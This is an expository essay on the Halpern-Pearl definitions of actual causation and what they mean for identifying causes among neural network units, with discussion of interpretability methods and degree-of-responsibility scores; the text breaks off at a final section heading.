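# Actual causation in large neural networks: why contingency-based definitions admit too many causes, and how they might be restricted

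## What is an actual cause, and what is a contingency?

Actual causation is the relation between a particular event and another that it brought about. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is a general claim, which is true even though many smokers never get the disease. "This man got cancer because he smoked" is a claim about what happened to one person. Philosophers call the second kind of claim actual, token or singular causation. Hitchcock (2021), in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, notes that people usually make such claims after the fact, when they know what happened, and that they matter most for moral responsibility and legal liability.

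We can ask the same sort of question about a trained neural network. Suppose it ranked one word above another on one prompt, and a researcher wants to know which of its internal parts caused the ranking on that occasion. The most influential formal definitions of a cause come from two computer scientists, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Under their definitions, an event is a cause if the outcome depends on it under some permitted contingency, which is a setting imposed on other variables while the event is tested. Halpern and Pearl had good reasons to allow contingencies, but those reasons come from small examples with three or four variables. In a network with many thousands of units, allowing them makes nearly every unit count as a cause.

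### Causal models, and a network as one of them

A causal model is a set of variables with structural equations that describe how their values depend on one another. Exogenous variables take their values from outside the model, and an assignment of values to all of them is called a context. Each endogenous variable has an equation that determines its value. In the standard example of a forest fire, L is 1 if lightning strikes, MD is 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match, and FF is 1 if the forest burns. If lightning or a match alone is enough to start the fire, the equation for the fire is FF = max(L, MD). If the wood is so wet that the fire needs both, the equation is FF = min(L, MD). Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, compare the equals sign to an assignment statement in a programming language. The right-hand side determines the left, not the reverse, so a fire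 that starts some other way does not make the arsonist drop a match.

An intervention deletes one variable's equation and sets that variable to a chosen value. Variables downstream are then recomputed from the remaining equations, while variables upstream keep their values. The definitions usually assume that the model is acyclic, so no variable feeds back into itself. In an acyclic model, the context determines a unique value for every endogenous variable, both before and after an intervention. A world is a complete assignment of values to the endogenous variables.

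The definition in Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* uses generic causal knowledge, such as the fact that lightning can start fires, to find the causes of one event in one fully specified situation. The model's equations already contain that generic knowledge, so the definition may look circular. Halpern and Pearl reply that they do not aim to reduce causation to something else.

A trained network fits this framework more neatly than a forest does. The input is the context. Each hidden unit is an endogenous variable whose value is its activation, the number it passes on, and the weights supply its equation. A typical unit computes h = f(w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ + c), where h₁ to hₙ are the activations of earlier units, the w's and c are numbers learned in training, and f is a simple nonlinear function. Each layer takes input only from earlier ones, so the model is acyclic. A language model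 that writes word by word takes its own output as input, but using a separate variable for each unit at each position removes the loop. Halpern and Pearl similarly time-stamp events in stories that seem to contain feedback.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, also assumes for simplicity that there are finitely many endogenous variables, each with finitely many possible values. Networks on real hardware satisfy this assumption. For example, an activation stored in 16 bits has at most 65,536 values. Formally, an outcome has to be a Boolean combination of statements of the form X = x. A language model gives a score to every token (a word or word fragment) that might come next, so an outcome could be "token A outscores token B". This meets the formal requirement because, with finitely many possible scores, it is a long "or" over the pairs of scores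 in which A's is higher.

An analyst can also treat a whole attention head, the component of a transformer that carries information from one token position to another, as a single variable whose value is a vector. The analyst intervenes on a unit or a head by overwriting its value partway through the computation and then running the later layers. Researchers call this activation patching when the new value comes from a run on a different input.

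Nobody has to argue about a network's equations. In stories and court cases, by contrast, people can agree on the definition of a cause and still disagree about the model, and Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, thinks the model is what they should argue about. For a network, people need to argue only about the choice of variables. That choice affects whether the words of the prompt can be causes, because only endogenous variables can be causes and the analyst would have to add some that copy the words.

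### Where the but-for test fails

An event is a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it, with nothing else altered by hand. To test whether X = x is a but-for cause, we set X to a contrast value x′ that it did not actually take, recompute the other variables from the equations, and check whether the outcome still holds. Halpern and Hitchcock describe this as perhaps the most widely used test of actual causation in injury law. To apply it to a neural network, we change one unit and rerun the network.

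The but-for test fails in two kinds of case. For the first, suppose that in the forest where either source is enough, the lightning strikes and the arsonist drops the match. Either one would have burned the forest down without the other, so the test implies that neither caused the fire, which is hard to accept.

The other case is pre-emption. An assassin poisons a drink, and a backup assassin is ready to poison it if the first does not. The victim drinks it and dies. Halpern and Hitchcock use four variables: A for the first assassin's poisoning, R for the backup's readiness, B for the backup's poisoning and D for the death. The equations are B = (1 − A) × R and D = max(A, B). In the actual context, A = 1 and R = 1, so B = 0 and D = 1. If A were 0, B would be 1 and the victim would still die. The death therefore does not depend on the first assassin's poisoning, even though that poisoning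 caused it.

Both structures are easy to build from network units. Suppose that two units have activations h₁ = h₂ = 1, and that token A's lead over token B is h₁ + h₂ − 0.5. Zeroing either unit reduces the lead from 1.5 to 0.5, so A still ranks above B. Or suppose that units a and r are both at 1, a third unit computes b = max(0, r − a), and the lead is a + b − 0.5. With a active, b is 0 and the lead is 0.5. Zeroing a raises b to 1, so the lead is still 0.5. An experimenter who zeroed one unit at a time would find no unit in either network that the ranking depended on.

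### The updated definition

Halpern and Pearl keep the but-for test but allow the tester to set other variables before changing the candidate cause. The values given to those other variables are the contingency. Setting them overrides the mechanisms that normally determine those variables but leaves the context unchanged.

The version of 2005, the updated definition, runs as follows. Take a causal model M in context u. The event X = x, where X may be one variable or several, is an actual cause of the outcome φ if these conditions hold:

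- AC1. X = x and φ are both true in the actual world.
- AC2. The endogenous variables divide into two sets, Z (which contains X) and W, and there are a contrast value x′ for X and a setting w for W such that:
  - (a) φ fails once X has the value x′ and W the values w. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
  - (b) φ holds while X keeps its actual value x, whichever of the variables in W take their values from w, and whichever of the variables in Z the tester pins to their actual values z\*. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z\*] φ for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z.
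- AC3. X is minimal: no smaller set of its variables satisfies AC1 and AC2.

The square brackets list the interventions, and the formula after them states what holds after the equations are solved with those interventions. Z is roughly the causal process that leads from X to the outcome, and W is the remaining variables. Clause (a) applies the but-for test under the contingency. Halpern and Pearl include clause (b) to counteract the permissiveness of clause (a). AC3 excludes irrelevant details from the cause. Without it, if dropping a match caused the fire, then dropping a match and sneezing would also count as a cause.

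A witness consists of a contrast value and a contingency that satisfy AC2, together with the world they produce. Its size is the number of variables in the contingency. If the contingency is empty, AC2 reduces to the but-for test, so every but-for cause is also a cause under this definition.

We can apply the definition to the forest fire, with L = 1 as the candidate cause. AC1 holds because the lightning and the fire both happened, and AC3 holds because L is a single variable. For AC2, we put MD in W and set it to 0. If L is also set to 0, the forest does not burn, which satisfies (a). If L keeps its actual value of 1, the forest burns whether MD is set to 0 or left alone, which satisfies (b). The lightning is therefore a cause, with a witness of size one. The match is a cause by the same argument with the roles swapped. Likewise, in the small network, h₁ and h₂ are each a cause of the ranking,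 with the other unit set to zero as the contingency.

To show that A = 1 caused the death in the poisoning example, we can hold B at 0, its actual value, while setting A to 0. Then nobody poisons the drink and the victim lives, so (a) holds. Clause (b) holds automatically, because setting variables to their actual values changes nothing while A stays at 1. We can also use a second witness, R = 0, in which the backup is not ready. It satisfies both clauses too, even though R was not actually 0.

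The backup's readiness, R = 1, is not a cause of the death, because it satisfies clause (a) but not clause (b). With A at its actual value, the victim dies whatever R is, so the death depends on R only if A is set to 0. Under that contingency the victim dies if the backup is ready and lives otherwise, so (a) holds. But B is on the path from R to D, and its actual value is 0 because the backup never touched the drink. If B is held at 0 while R stays at 1 and A at 0, the victim lives. The outcome changes even though R keeps its actual value, so clause (b) rules out this contingency. Halpern and Hitchcock's intuition is that readiness could be a cause of death only if the backup had actually put poison in the drink. The unit r in the second small network fails for the same reason, since its only route to the output runs through b, which was inactive.

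### The case behind the 2005 revision

Halpern and Pearl's original definition, of 2001, had a weaker clause (b). It required the outcome to persist when all of W took the values w, but not when only some of W did. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern 2008) retells a counterexample found by Mark Hopkins and Pearl. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. In fact, A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C loads and shoots his own. A's loading the gun surely did not cause the death, since nobody fired that gun. But in the contingency where B shoots and C does not, the death depends on whether A loads the gun, so A's loading it is a cause under the original clause.

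The updated clause also requires the effect to occur when only part of the contingency is applied. If C is stopped but B still does not shoot, the prisoner lives even though A loaded the gun, so A's loading does not count as a cause. Hitchcock is not convinced that the case called for a new definition. He thinks the original one gives the right answer if the model gains one more variable, because the case is one of pre-emption and the simple model leaves that structure out.

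Under the original definition, a cause is always a single event. Halpern and Pearl claimed the same for the updated definition, but Halpern later showed that it allows a cause made up of several events. Suppose voters A and B both vote for a candidate, and two scanners record B's vote. The candidate wins if A votes for the candidate or if both scanners read 1, but A will tamper with the scanners and set them to 0 if A does not vote for the candidate. The two scanner readings together are a cause of the win, but neither is a cause by itself. The win can depend on the scanners only if A does not vote for the candidate, and then A's tampering sets to 0 any scanner that the tester does not fix.

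Halpern also proved that joint causes of this sort cannot occur when the candidate variables are independent of all the other variables, as they are in most textbook examples. Units beyond the first layer of a network usually depend on many others, so such causes may occur there.

### The modified definition

Further counterexamples led to the 2015 version. In one, due to Brad Weslake, a lamp has three switches, each of which can be at −1, 0 or 1, and is on if at least two switches match. Switch A is at 1 and switches B and C are both at −1, so the lamp is on because B and C match, and A seems to have nothing to do with it. Yet A = 1 is a cause under the updated definition. If B is moved to 1 and C stays at −1, the lamp is on when A is at 1 and off when A is at 0, and clause (b) is satisfied.

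Jonathan Livengood gives the example of an election that one candidate wins by 17 votes to 2. The two dissenters don't count as causes of the victory. But if a third candidate also runs and gets no votes, the dissenters do count as causes, because we can now consider a contingency in which eight of the winner's supporters vote for the third candidate instead. The winner then leads by only 9 votes to 8, and a dissenter could force a tie by switching to the third candidate.

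Some of these cases can be handled by adding variables to the model, and others by ranking contingencies by how normal they are. Halpern found that neither remedy was always satisfactory, so he restricted the contingencies themselves. His modified definition keeps AC1 and AC3 but makes AC2 much shorter. AC2 now requires a set W of variables, whose actual values are w, and a contrast value x′ such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. This means that when X is changed, other variables may be held fixed only at their actual values. Clause (b) is dropped because it would now always be satisfied.

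Freezing a variable is still an intervention. In the poisoning, B would have risen to 1 when A was set to 0, and freezing B holds it at 0 instead. This is the same witness that already showed the first assassin to be a cause, so he still counts as one, and the backup's readiness still does not.

The modified definition gives a different result for the forest fire. The argument that the lightning was a cause needed the match set to 0, but its actual value was 1. With the match held at 1, the forest burns whatever the lightning does, so L = 1 is not a cause, and by the same reasoning neither is MD = 1. If both are changed, the forest doesn't burn. No smaller change is enough, so the pair L = 1 and MD = 1 is the cause, and each of its members is only part of a cause. In the wet forest, which needs both sources to burn, each is a but-for cause and therefore a cause by itself. The modified definition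 thus distinguishes two forests that the updated definition treats alike, but it also implies that the lightning alone did not cause the fire in the dry forest. Halpern and Pearl had considered holding other variables at their actual values in 2005 and decided against it, because they thought that some genuine causes show up only when other variables take non-actual values. One of their examples was a version of the dry forest with two arsonists.

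Halpern proved that any part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under the updated one. The reverse does not hold. In the lamp example, switch A is a cause under the updated definition but not part of any cause under the modified one. A fails the modified test by itself, and AC3 rules out any larger set containing B or C because each is a but-for cause.

A proposed witness is also much easier to check under the modified definition. One sets the candidate to its contrast value, freezes W and computes the outcome, which for a network takes a single run. Clause (b) of the updated definition adds a check for every combination of subsets of W and Z. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* reports that testing AC2 is Σ₂ᵖ-complete under the updated definition but NP-complete under the modified one. Finding a witness can still be very hard.

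Under both definitions, what counts as a cause depends on which variables the model includes, as the two running examples show. The victim dies unless A and R are both 0, and the forest burns unless L and MD are both 0, so the outcome is the same function of the two inputs in both examples. The models differ only in the intermediate variable B. Halpern adds a similar variable to the forest model, representing a fire that the match starts in the absence of lightning. The lightning alone is then a cause, and the match is not even part of one. He regards this as a strength, since a modeller who includes such a variable evidently cares how the fire started.

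That defence is weaker for a network, because training put b between r and the output without regard to anyone's interests. The analyst does, however, choose how finely to divide the network into variables. If the analyst folds b into the equation for the output, so that only a, r and the output remain, r becomes part of a cause under the modified definition and a full cause under the updated one, although the network's weights haven't changed.

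## Why does almost every neuron pass the test?

*What caused what?* (2017) points out that counterfactual definitions of actual causation all require at least one permissible setting of the other variables under which the outcome depends on the candidate cause. The definitions differ over which settings are permissible. This requirement is demanding in a story with four variables, where there are few settings to try, but a large network has so many settings that a suitable one almost always exists.

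### Three freedoms

Finding a witness means choosing a contrast value for the candidate cause, the variables in the contingency, and the values those variables take. Under the but-for test, the tester chooses only the contrast value. The modified definition also lets the tester choose the variables, but fixes them at their actual values. The updated definition lets the tester choose all three and relies on clause (b) to rule out bad choices.

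Choosing which variables go in the cause and which in the contingency already makes the search huge. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026) looked for every minimal cause of a prediction under the modified definition in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*. Their variables were yes-or-no features of the network's input, such as whether a loan applicant has a high income, rather than its neurons. Each feature can be in the candidate cause, be in the contingency, or follow its own equation, so 28 features give 3²⁸ combinations, or about 23 trillion. Their algorithm handled models of this size in under 180 seconds per prediction by ruling out large groups of combinations at once. With 30 features, it finished in time for only two-thirds of the predictions. For 1,000 neurons, the number of combinations is about 10⁴⁷⁷, and it would be larger if each neuron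 had more than one possible contrast value.

Some very small networks show why a search usually succeeds, which a large search space alone does not guarantee. These networks and the general rules that follow from them are direct applications of the definitions, not results from the published literature.

### One small contributor

Suppose three units in the same layer feed a readout that fires when the sum of their contributions reaches 10. A unit's contribution is its activation times its weight into the readout. Units a, b and c contribute 5, 5 and 1, so the sum is 11 and the readout fires. Removing a or b lowers the sum to 6, so each is a but-for cause. Removing c leaves 10, so the readout still fires.

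Whether c is a cause depends on which values the model allows. Suppose that each unit is either on, with the contribution just given, or off, with a contribution of 0. Whether c is on or off, the readout fires if a and b together contribute 10 and does not fire if they contribute 0 or 5. So c is never decisive, and it is not a cause under either definition.

Now suppose that a contingency may also lower b to 4.5. The sum is then 10.5 with c on and 9.5 with c off, which satisfies clause (a). For clause (b), we keep c at 1 and check that the readout fires whether or not we lower b. It does, because the sum is 10.5 or 11, and pinning a at its actual value changes nothing. The clause holds because the contingency only lowers the sum, so undoing any part of it moves the sum further above the threshold. The small unit is therefore a cause under the updated definition.

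Under the modified definition, c is still not a cause, because b has to stay at 5. It is also not part of a cause, because any set that includes c and stops the readout must also include a or b. Each of those is a cause by itself, so AC3 rules out the larger set.

If c itself can go to −2, the sum falls to 8 and the readout stops. Any negative contribution from c would have the same effect. The small unit is then a but-for cause without any contingency, so both definitions count it as a cause.

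| Values the model allows | Is c a but-for cause? | Is c a cause under the modified definition? | Is c a cause under the updated definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every unit is on or off | No | No | No |
| b may also contribute 4.5 | No | No | Yes |
| c may also contribute −2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The rows differ only in the values that a unit could have had; the weights, the input and every activation in the actual run are the same. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* includes a similar case about pollution. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of a pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. Under the updated definition, B is a cause if A could have dumped some intermediate amount, such as 50 kilograms, but not if A's only options were 0 and 100. Halpern doubts that B's status should depend on what A could have dumped, and says the right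 answer is not clear.

Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, objects to contingencies like b = 4.5 for a different reason. He starts from the common idea that a cause is a necessary element of a set of events that was sufficient for the effect. The updated definition lets the supposedly sufficient set contain events that never happened, such as b = 4.5. If c cannot be negative, the actual events a = 5 and b = 5 were sufficient without c. If c can be negative, a and b no longer guarantee that the readout fires, and c = 1 becomes a necessary part of the set that does. Requiring actual events therefore restricts the contingency's values but not the contrast value.

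### Units that were silent or on the other side

A unit can count as a cause of the readout's firing without having helped it fire. Suppose a fourth unit, d, was silent and contributed 0, but could have contributed −2. If it had, the sum would have been 9 and the readout would not have fired, so d = 0 is a but-for cause. Likewise, the absence of an obstacle that could have blocked a robot's path counts as a cause of the robot's arrival.

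Now suppose that d actually contributed −0.5, making the sum 10.5. Although d lowered the sum, it could have lowered it further. A contribution of −2 would have brought the sum down to 9 and prevented the firing, so d = −0.5 is also a but-for cause of the firing. Livengood's dissenters counted as causes only with a third candidate and eight defectors, but a unit that lowers the sum counts as a cause if its range is wide enough.

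The same reasoning applies to any readout that fires when a sum reaches a threshold. The margin is the amount by which the actual sum exceeds the threshold. A unit is a but-for cause if its contribution could have been lower by more than the margin. Under the updated definition, a unit is a cause if its contribution could have been lower at all, provided that contributions vary smoothly and the other units together have room to fall by the margin. The tester lowers the other units' contributions until the sum equals the threshold, and then any drop in the candidate's contribution stops the readout from firing. Clause (b) holds for the same reason as before. A unit already making its lowest possible contribution is never a cause, because changing it could not lower the sum.

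This rule also covers units far from the output. Suppose a unit in an early layer has a contrast value that would lower the contribution of just one last-layer unit, h. We put the other last-layer units in the contingency and lower their contributions until the sum only just reaches the threshold with h at its actual value. Changing the early unit to its contrast value now lowers h's contribution and stops the readout. For clause (b), we return the early unit to its actual value, which also returns h to its actual value. Every other last-layer unit is at either its actual value or its contingency value, and the sum stays at or above the threshold in every combination, so the early unit is a cause.

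A language model's ranking of two tokens has this form if the variables include the entries of the last internal vector, from which the model computes its scores. Token A's lead over token B is a weighted sum of those entries, up to a positive scaling factor. There are often thousands of entries, and changing an early neuron will usually change many of them. Unless all of these changes increase A's lead, at least one entry's contribution to the lead falls, which makes the neuron a cause of A's ranking above B.

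The updated definition is therefore close to a test of whether a neuron can affect the output at all. Whether it can depends mostly on the architecture and the values that the model allows, and only slightly on the particular run, even though actual causation was supposed to be about the particular run.

### Effects that cancel out

The modified definition does not allow the tester to lower b to 4.5, but it still lets the tester choose which variables to hold at their actual values, which leaves considerable freedom in a deep network. *WHY SO? or WHY NO?* (Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues, 2009) discusses a game that shows the effect of this freedom. Players A and B each have a switch, and a third player, C, gets a shock if the two switches are in the same position. B wants to shock C and always copies A's switch, so C gets a shock whatever A does. Yet if B is held at its actual value while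 A's switch moves, the positions differ and C is safe. A's move therefore counts as a cause of an outcome that A could not have prevented. Meliou and colleagues raise this against the updated definition, but the witness uses only B's actual value, so A's move is also a cause under the modified definition.

Wide networks offer many more chances of this kind. Suppose that an early unit feeds 1,000 later ones, which feed the readout but not each other. Changing the early unit would raise the contributions of 500 of them by 0.01 each and lower the other 500 by the same amount, leaving the sum unchanged. But the tester may freeze the 500 that would have risen, and then the sum falls by 5. If the margin is 3, the readout stops, so the early unit is a cause under the modified definition even though changing it alone does not affect the sum.

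In general, the but-for test compares the margin with the net effect over all routes. The modified definition compares it with the total effect over only the harmful routes, at least where the routes do not interact. When there are thousands of routes with mixed signs, that total can be many times larger than the net effect. The modified definition still requires the total to exceed the actual margin, so it admits fewer units than the updated definition, which lets the tester shrink the margin first.

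### Eleven equal units

The modified definition has a different problem when several units do the same job. Suppose eleven units are on, each contributes 1, and the readout fires when the sum reaches 6. Turning off any one unit leaves a sum of 10, so no single unit is a but-for cause.

Under the updated definition, each of the eleven units is a cause. To show this for any one of them, we can turn off five of the others, which leaves six on. Turning off that unit as well leaves five, so the readout stops. Clause (b) holds because restoring any of the first five only raises the sum.

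Under the modified definition, no single unit is a cause, because we cannot turn off the five others as a contingency, and freezing them at their actual values does not help. The readout stops only if at least six units change, and AC3 excludes any set with more than six. The causes are therefore the 462 sets of exactly six units. Every unit belongs to 252 of these sets, so every unit is still part of a cause. The modified definition thus admits more causes than the updated definition, though they are sets rather than single units. With 101 units and a threshold of 51, the updated definition gives 101 causes and the modified definition gives about 2 × 10²⁹.

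Halpern's treatment of the 17–2 election has the same structure. He writes that any ten of the winner's supporters together are a cause of the victory, but eight are enough, since eight defections to the loser turn 17–2 into 9–10. There are 24,310 ways to choose the eight.

Strobel and colleagues found that multiple causes are also common in practice. Under the modified definition, 68.7% of the predictions they analysed had more than one minimal cause. Their models were small and their variables were input features, so we cannot infer from this figure how many sets of neurons would qualify as causes in a language model.

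### Where the argument stops

The arguments above don't prove that every neuron is a cause of every output, because they used contingencies that push the sum in one direction only, so undoing part of a contingency is harmless. When units interact, a witness may need several changes that work only in combination, and clause (b) can rule out such a witness.

For example, suppose that a readout fires when a × b + c reaches 1, that all three activations must lie between 0 and 1, and that a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1. This case has the same structure as the prisoner and the unfired gun. The tester would have to raise b and lower c together, but lowering c alone stops the readout from firing, so clause (b) excludes a, as it excluded the loading of the gun. Attention heads and gated units both multiply activations together, so trained networks can contain this pattern. But the exclusion depends on the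 range allowed for a. If a may go to −1, the tester can raise b to 1 and leave c alone. The sum is then 2 when a is 1 and 0 when a is −1. If b goes back to 0 while a stays at 1, the sum is 1 and the readout still fires. Both clauses therefore hold, and a counts as a cause.

The activation function limits which contrast values are possible. A rectified linear unit outputs max(0, z), where z is its total input, so its output is never negative. If such a unit is off and its weight favours the outcome, its contribution is already as low as it can be, and it cannot be a cause through that weight. In a layer where 80% of the units are off and half the weights favour the outcome, this could rule out 40% of the units. "Almost every neuron" would then be an exaggeration, at least for a layer that feeds the readout directly. The exaggeration is smaller for the gated units in many recent language models,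 whose activations can have either sign.

Normalisation layers impose another limit. A common kind divides each entry of a vector by the root mean square of all the entries. In a vector with 4,096 entries, no entry can then exceed 64, however large it was beforehand, which limits how much a single neuron can change the next layer's input. At the last step, though, this does little to stop a neuron from changing which of two tokens scores higher. Normalisation divides one token's lead over the other by a positive number, which changes the lead's size but not its sign, as long as the model adds no constant afterwards.

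Finally, some units have no active path to the outcome. When a language model predicts the word after a 100-token prompt, the last layer's neurons at the first 99 positions cannot affect the prediction, because their output is not used. Other units connect to the outcome only through a rectified unit that stays off whatever values those units take. No contingency that passes clause (b) makes these units causes, as the inactive backup in the poisoning network showed.

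So if the model allows a wide, finely graded range of values, nearly every unit with a live path to the output is a cause under the updated definition. The exceptions are units ruled out by clause (b) or by a floor on their contribution, and how many of these a given trained network contains has to be measured.

### Is a long list of causes a mistake?

Some defenders of the Halpern–Pearl approach would accept all of this but deny that it is a problem, because they separate identifying causes from choosing the important ones. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, each of the eleven voters is a cause of the victory under the updated definition, and *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) comments that this "does not seem so unreasonable". However, the definition does not capture that each voter would have mattered more in a 6–5 vote. Chockler and Halpern, in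 *Responsibility and Blame*, measure that difference with a separate score, the degree of responsibility.

There is also a practical argument for this view. A risk model might rate a loan applicant as high-risk because of income and, independently, because of expenses. Strobel and colleagues point out that reporting only one of these would hide the other, and that people who audit or debug a model want to see every minimal cause. They also found that some extra causes come from a poor causal model rather than the definition. In a case study of the US food-assistance programme, ignoring the dependencies between input features more than doubled the median number of causes, and 14.9% of the reported causes were spurious according to their causal model.

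Listing the causes first and then scoring them works well for the election. The list contains the eleven voters and leaves out anyone who did not vote, so it is informative even before scoring. In a large network, the list under the updated definition contains most of the units that have any route to the output. A researcher could have written much the same list from the wiring diagram, without running the model on the prompt. The defence is coherent, but in a large network nearly all the useful information then has to come from the scoring.

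Stricter definitions can exclude too much. In their review of Halpern's book *Actual Causality*, Rosenberg and Glymour describe a gang leader who orders a henchman to join him in a shooting. The henchman always obeys, both of them shoot, and either shot would have killed the victim. Under the modified definition, the leader is a but-for cause, because if he had not fired, neither would the henchman. The henchman is not a cause by himself, because the leader's shot would have been enough, and AC3 rules out the pair because the leader is a cause by himself. The henchman is therefore not even part of a cause, which Rosenberg and Glymour call "a morally intolerable result".

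The same structure can occur among neurons, although it raises no moral question there. Suppose that one unit copies another, both drive the output, and either is enough. As long as neither activation can be negative, the modified definition counts the original as a cause and excludes the copy, although the copy did exactly what the original did. A researcher who wants to remove the behaviour would need to know about both. The updated definition includes the copy, because it allows the original to be turned off as a contingency.

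### What tests without contingencies miss

Interpretability researchers rarely apply either definition. They usually change one component, rerun the network and measure the effect, which is a graded version of the but-for test. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argued that this practice systematically misses redundant causes. In his main example, two neurons each push a third close to its maximum. When both are active, removing either one makes little difference, so a researcher testing one component at a time may conclude that neither contributes. A continuous measure does not avoid the problem, because researchers usually keep only the components whose effects exceed some cutoff.

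Mueller rejected the reply that missing a few components is acceptable. Networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, so the omissions could hide particular kinds of mechanism rather than a random sample. He did not think researchers could test every combination of components, and instead suggested greedy searches over sets and more varied interventions, such as activating components that were off as well as removing ones that were on.

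He also cited backup behaviour in language models, in which some attention heads take over when a researcher removes others. He classed this as pre-emption, and wrote that simple removal would find the original component but not the backup. But removal finds the original only if the backup compensates incompletely, and the backup in the network modelled on the poisoning compensates fully. Missing an inactive backup means missing part of the mechanism, which matters for predicting what the network would do after an edit, but it does not mean missing a cause under either Halpern–Pearl definition.

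Tests of single components can also miss the intermediate steps of a computation. In Pythia 70M, a small language model, earlier researchers had found an internal feature that promotes the next item in a list, but their test had not shown what the feature was computed from. Mueller reran their method with the feature's activation as the outcome instead of the model's final prediction. He found earlier features that responded to particular numbers, then to sequences of numbers, and then to increasing sequences. He also found features that responded to numbers inside citations, but was unsure whether these were useful. He warned that including every such local dependency would make the graph too large to read. So the trade-off between missing causes and admitting too many appears even without contingencies.

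Mueller's evidence for the plateau case was weaker than his evidence for backups. He acknowledged that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination, in which several active components are each enough for the same effect, in a large language model. He noted that when several components push the same way, their effects often add up, so a test of single components can detect each one's effect. *Representation in large language models* (2025) less cautiously describes causal overdetermination, or redundancy, as "a ubiquitous feature" of neural networks. But redundancy and overdetermination are not quite the same, because a network can be redundant in the sense that it survives the loss of many units without any two of them being individually enough for a particular output.

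A later paper, *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), describes the blind spot more precisely. It analyses circuits, the subnetworks that carry out a task, as combinations of three kinds of gate. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an ADDER sums their effects. Researchers can test a connection by noising, which puts an activation from a corrupted input into a normal run, or by denoising, which puts a normal activation into a corrupted run. The paper proves that both methods recover complete ADDER gates, but only noising recovers complete AND gates and only denoising recovers complete OR gates.

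In the forest fire examples, noising resembles the but-for test, which counts both the lightning and the match as causes in the wet forest and neither in the dry one. Denoising resembles a test under a contingency. It starts with both absent and restores one, which is enough to start a fire in the dry forest but not in the wet one. The updated definition allows other variables to be given non-actual values. Denoising in effect uses some of this freedom, but the corrupted input sets those values all at once, so the tester cannot adjust them unit by unit until the candidate matters.

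Recent evidence also suggests that redundancy has limits. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studied how four models represent the difference between living and non-living things. For each model, the researchers took the smallest circuit that reached a faithfulness score of 0.85, deleted its connections and ran the same search on what was left. The circuits found in the second search performed near zero in all four models, which counts against a strong, compact backup circuit for that concept. The search could still have missed a backup spread thinly over many connections. It could also have missed redundancy inside the original circuit, because the researchers removed that circuit as a whole.

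## Does limiting the size of the witness help?

The updated definition admits nearly every neuron partly because the tester may change any number of other variables to find a witness. One remedy is to give an event less weight when it requires more changes, as Chockler and Halpern do with the degree of responsibility. If the tester must change at least k other variables before the outcome depends on an event, the event's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1). A but-for cause requires no changes, so its degree is 1, and an event that is not a cause has degree 0.

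In the readout with eleven equal units and a threshold of 6, the tester has to turn off five units before turning off a sixth changes the output, so k = 5 and each unit has degree 1/6. The same holds for each voter in an 11–0 vote, whereas each winning voter in a 6–5 vote has degree 1. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) cites psychological studies in which the degree matched, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility.

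The score also separates large contributors from small ones. In the readout that fires at 10, the but-for causes a and b have degree 1, while the small unit c, which becomes a but-for cause only after one change to b, has degree 1/2.

### From a score to a cut-off

An analyst can shorten the list by choosing a cap K and counting an event as a cause only if k is at most K, which means its degree is at least 1/(K + 1). In the eleven-unit readout, a cap of 4 leaves no causes and a cap of 5 admits all eleven units. In the larger version, with 101 units and a threshold of 51, each unit needs 50 changes, so any cap below 50 leaves the firing without a cause. The right cap depends on how redundant the mechanism is, which the analyst usually doesn't know in advance. A low cap also removes causes from the most redundant mechanisms first, although Halpern and Pearl allowed contingencies partly to find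 causes in such cases.

A cap on k also doesn't limit how many variables the tester can freeze at their actual values. Under the definition that Aleksandrowicz and colleagues give, k includes only variables whose value in the contingency differs from their actual value. In the earlier example, an early unit's effects on 1,000 later units cancel out unless the tester freezes the 500 that would have risen. The frozen units all keep their actual values, so k = 0 and the early unit gets degree 1, like a but-for cause, which means that no cap on k can exclude it.

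Under the modified definition, contingencies contain only frozen variables, so a measure of their size has to count those; a count of changed values would always be zero. Strobel and colleagues define the degree as 1/(N + 1), where N is the size of the smallest contingency. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) uses 1/(|X| + |Z|), where |X| is the number of variables in the cause and |Z| the number frozen. The two formulas agree when the cause is a single variable. At 0.01 per unit, the tester must freeze 301 units to overcome the margin of 3, so the early unit's degree is 1/302 and even a generous cap on witness size excludes it.

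The two formulas give joint causes different degrees, although both papers credit Halpern's book *Actual Causality*. In the eleven-unit readout, the causes under the modified definition are sets of six units, none of which needs a contingency. Strobel and colleagues' formula gives each set degree 1. Woydt and colleagues' formula gives 1/6, which is also the degree of each single unit under the updated definition. The modified definition moves redundancy from the contingency into the cause, so Strobel and colleagues' formula leaves it out by ignoring the size of the cause.

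Capping only the number of frozen variables can add causes. Woydt and colleagues discuss a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it otherwise. Under the modified definition, Suzy's throw and her hit are each a cause because Billy's miss can be frozen, and Billy's throw is not part of any cause. If nothing can be frozen, neither of Suzy's events is a cause by itself. The minimal sets are then four pairs, two of which include Billy's throw. AC3 had excluded these pairs only because each contains one of Suzy's events, which was a cause by itself. Capping |X| + |Z| at 2 avoids the problem here, because each of Suzy's events is again a cause with Billy's miss frozen, so AC3 excludes the pairs.

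### How large is the search?

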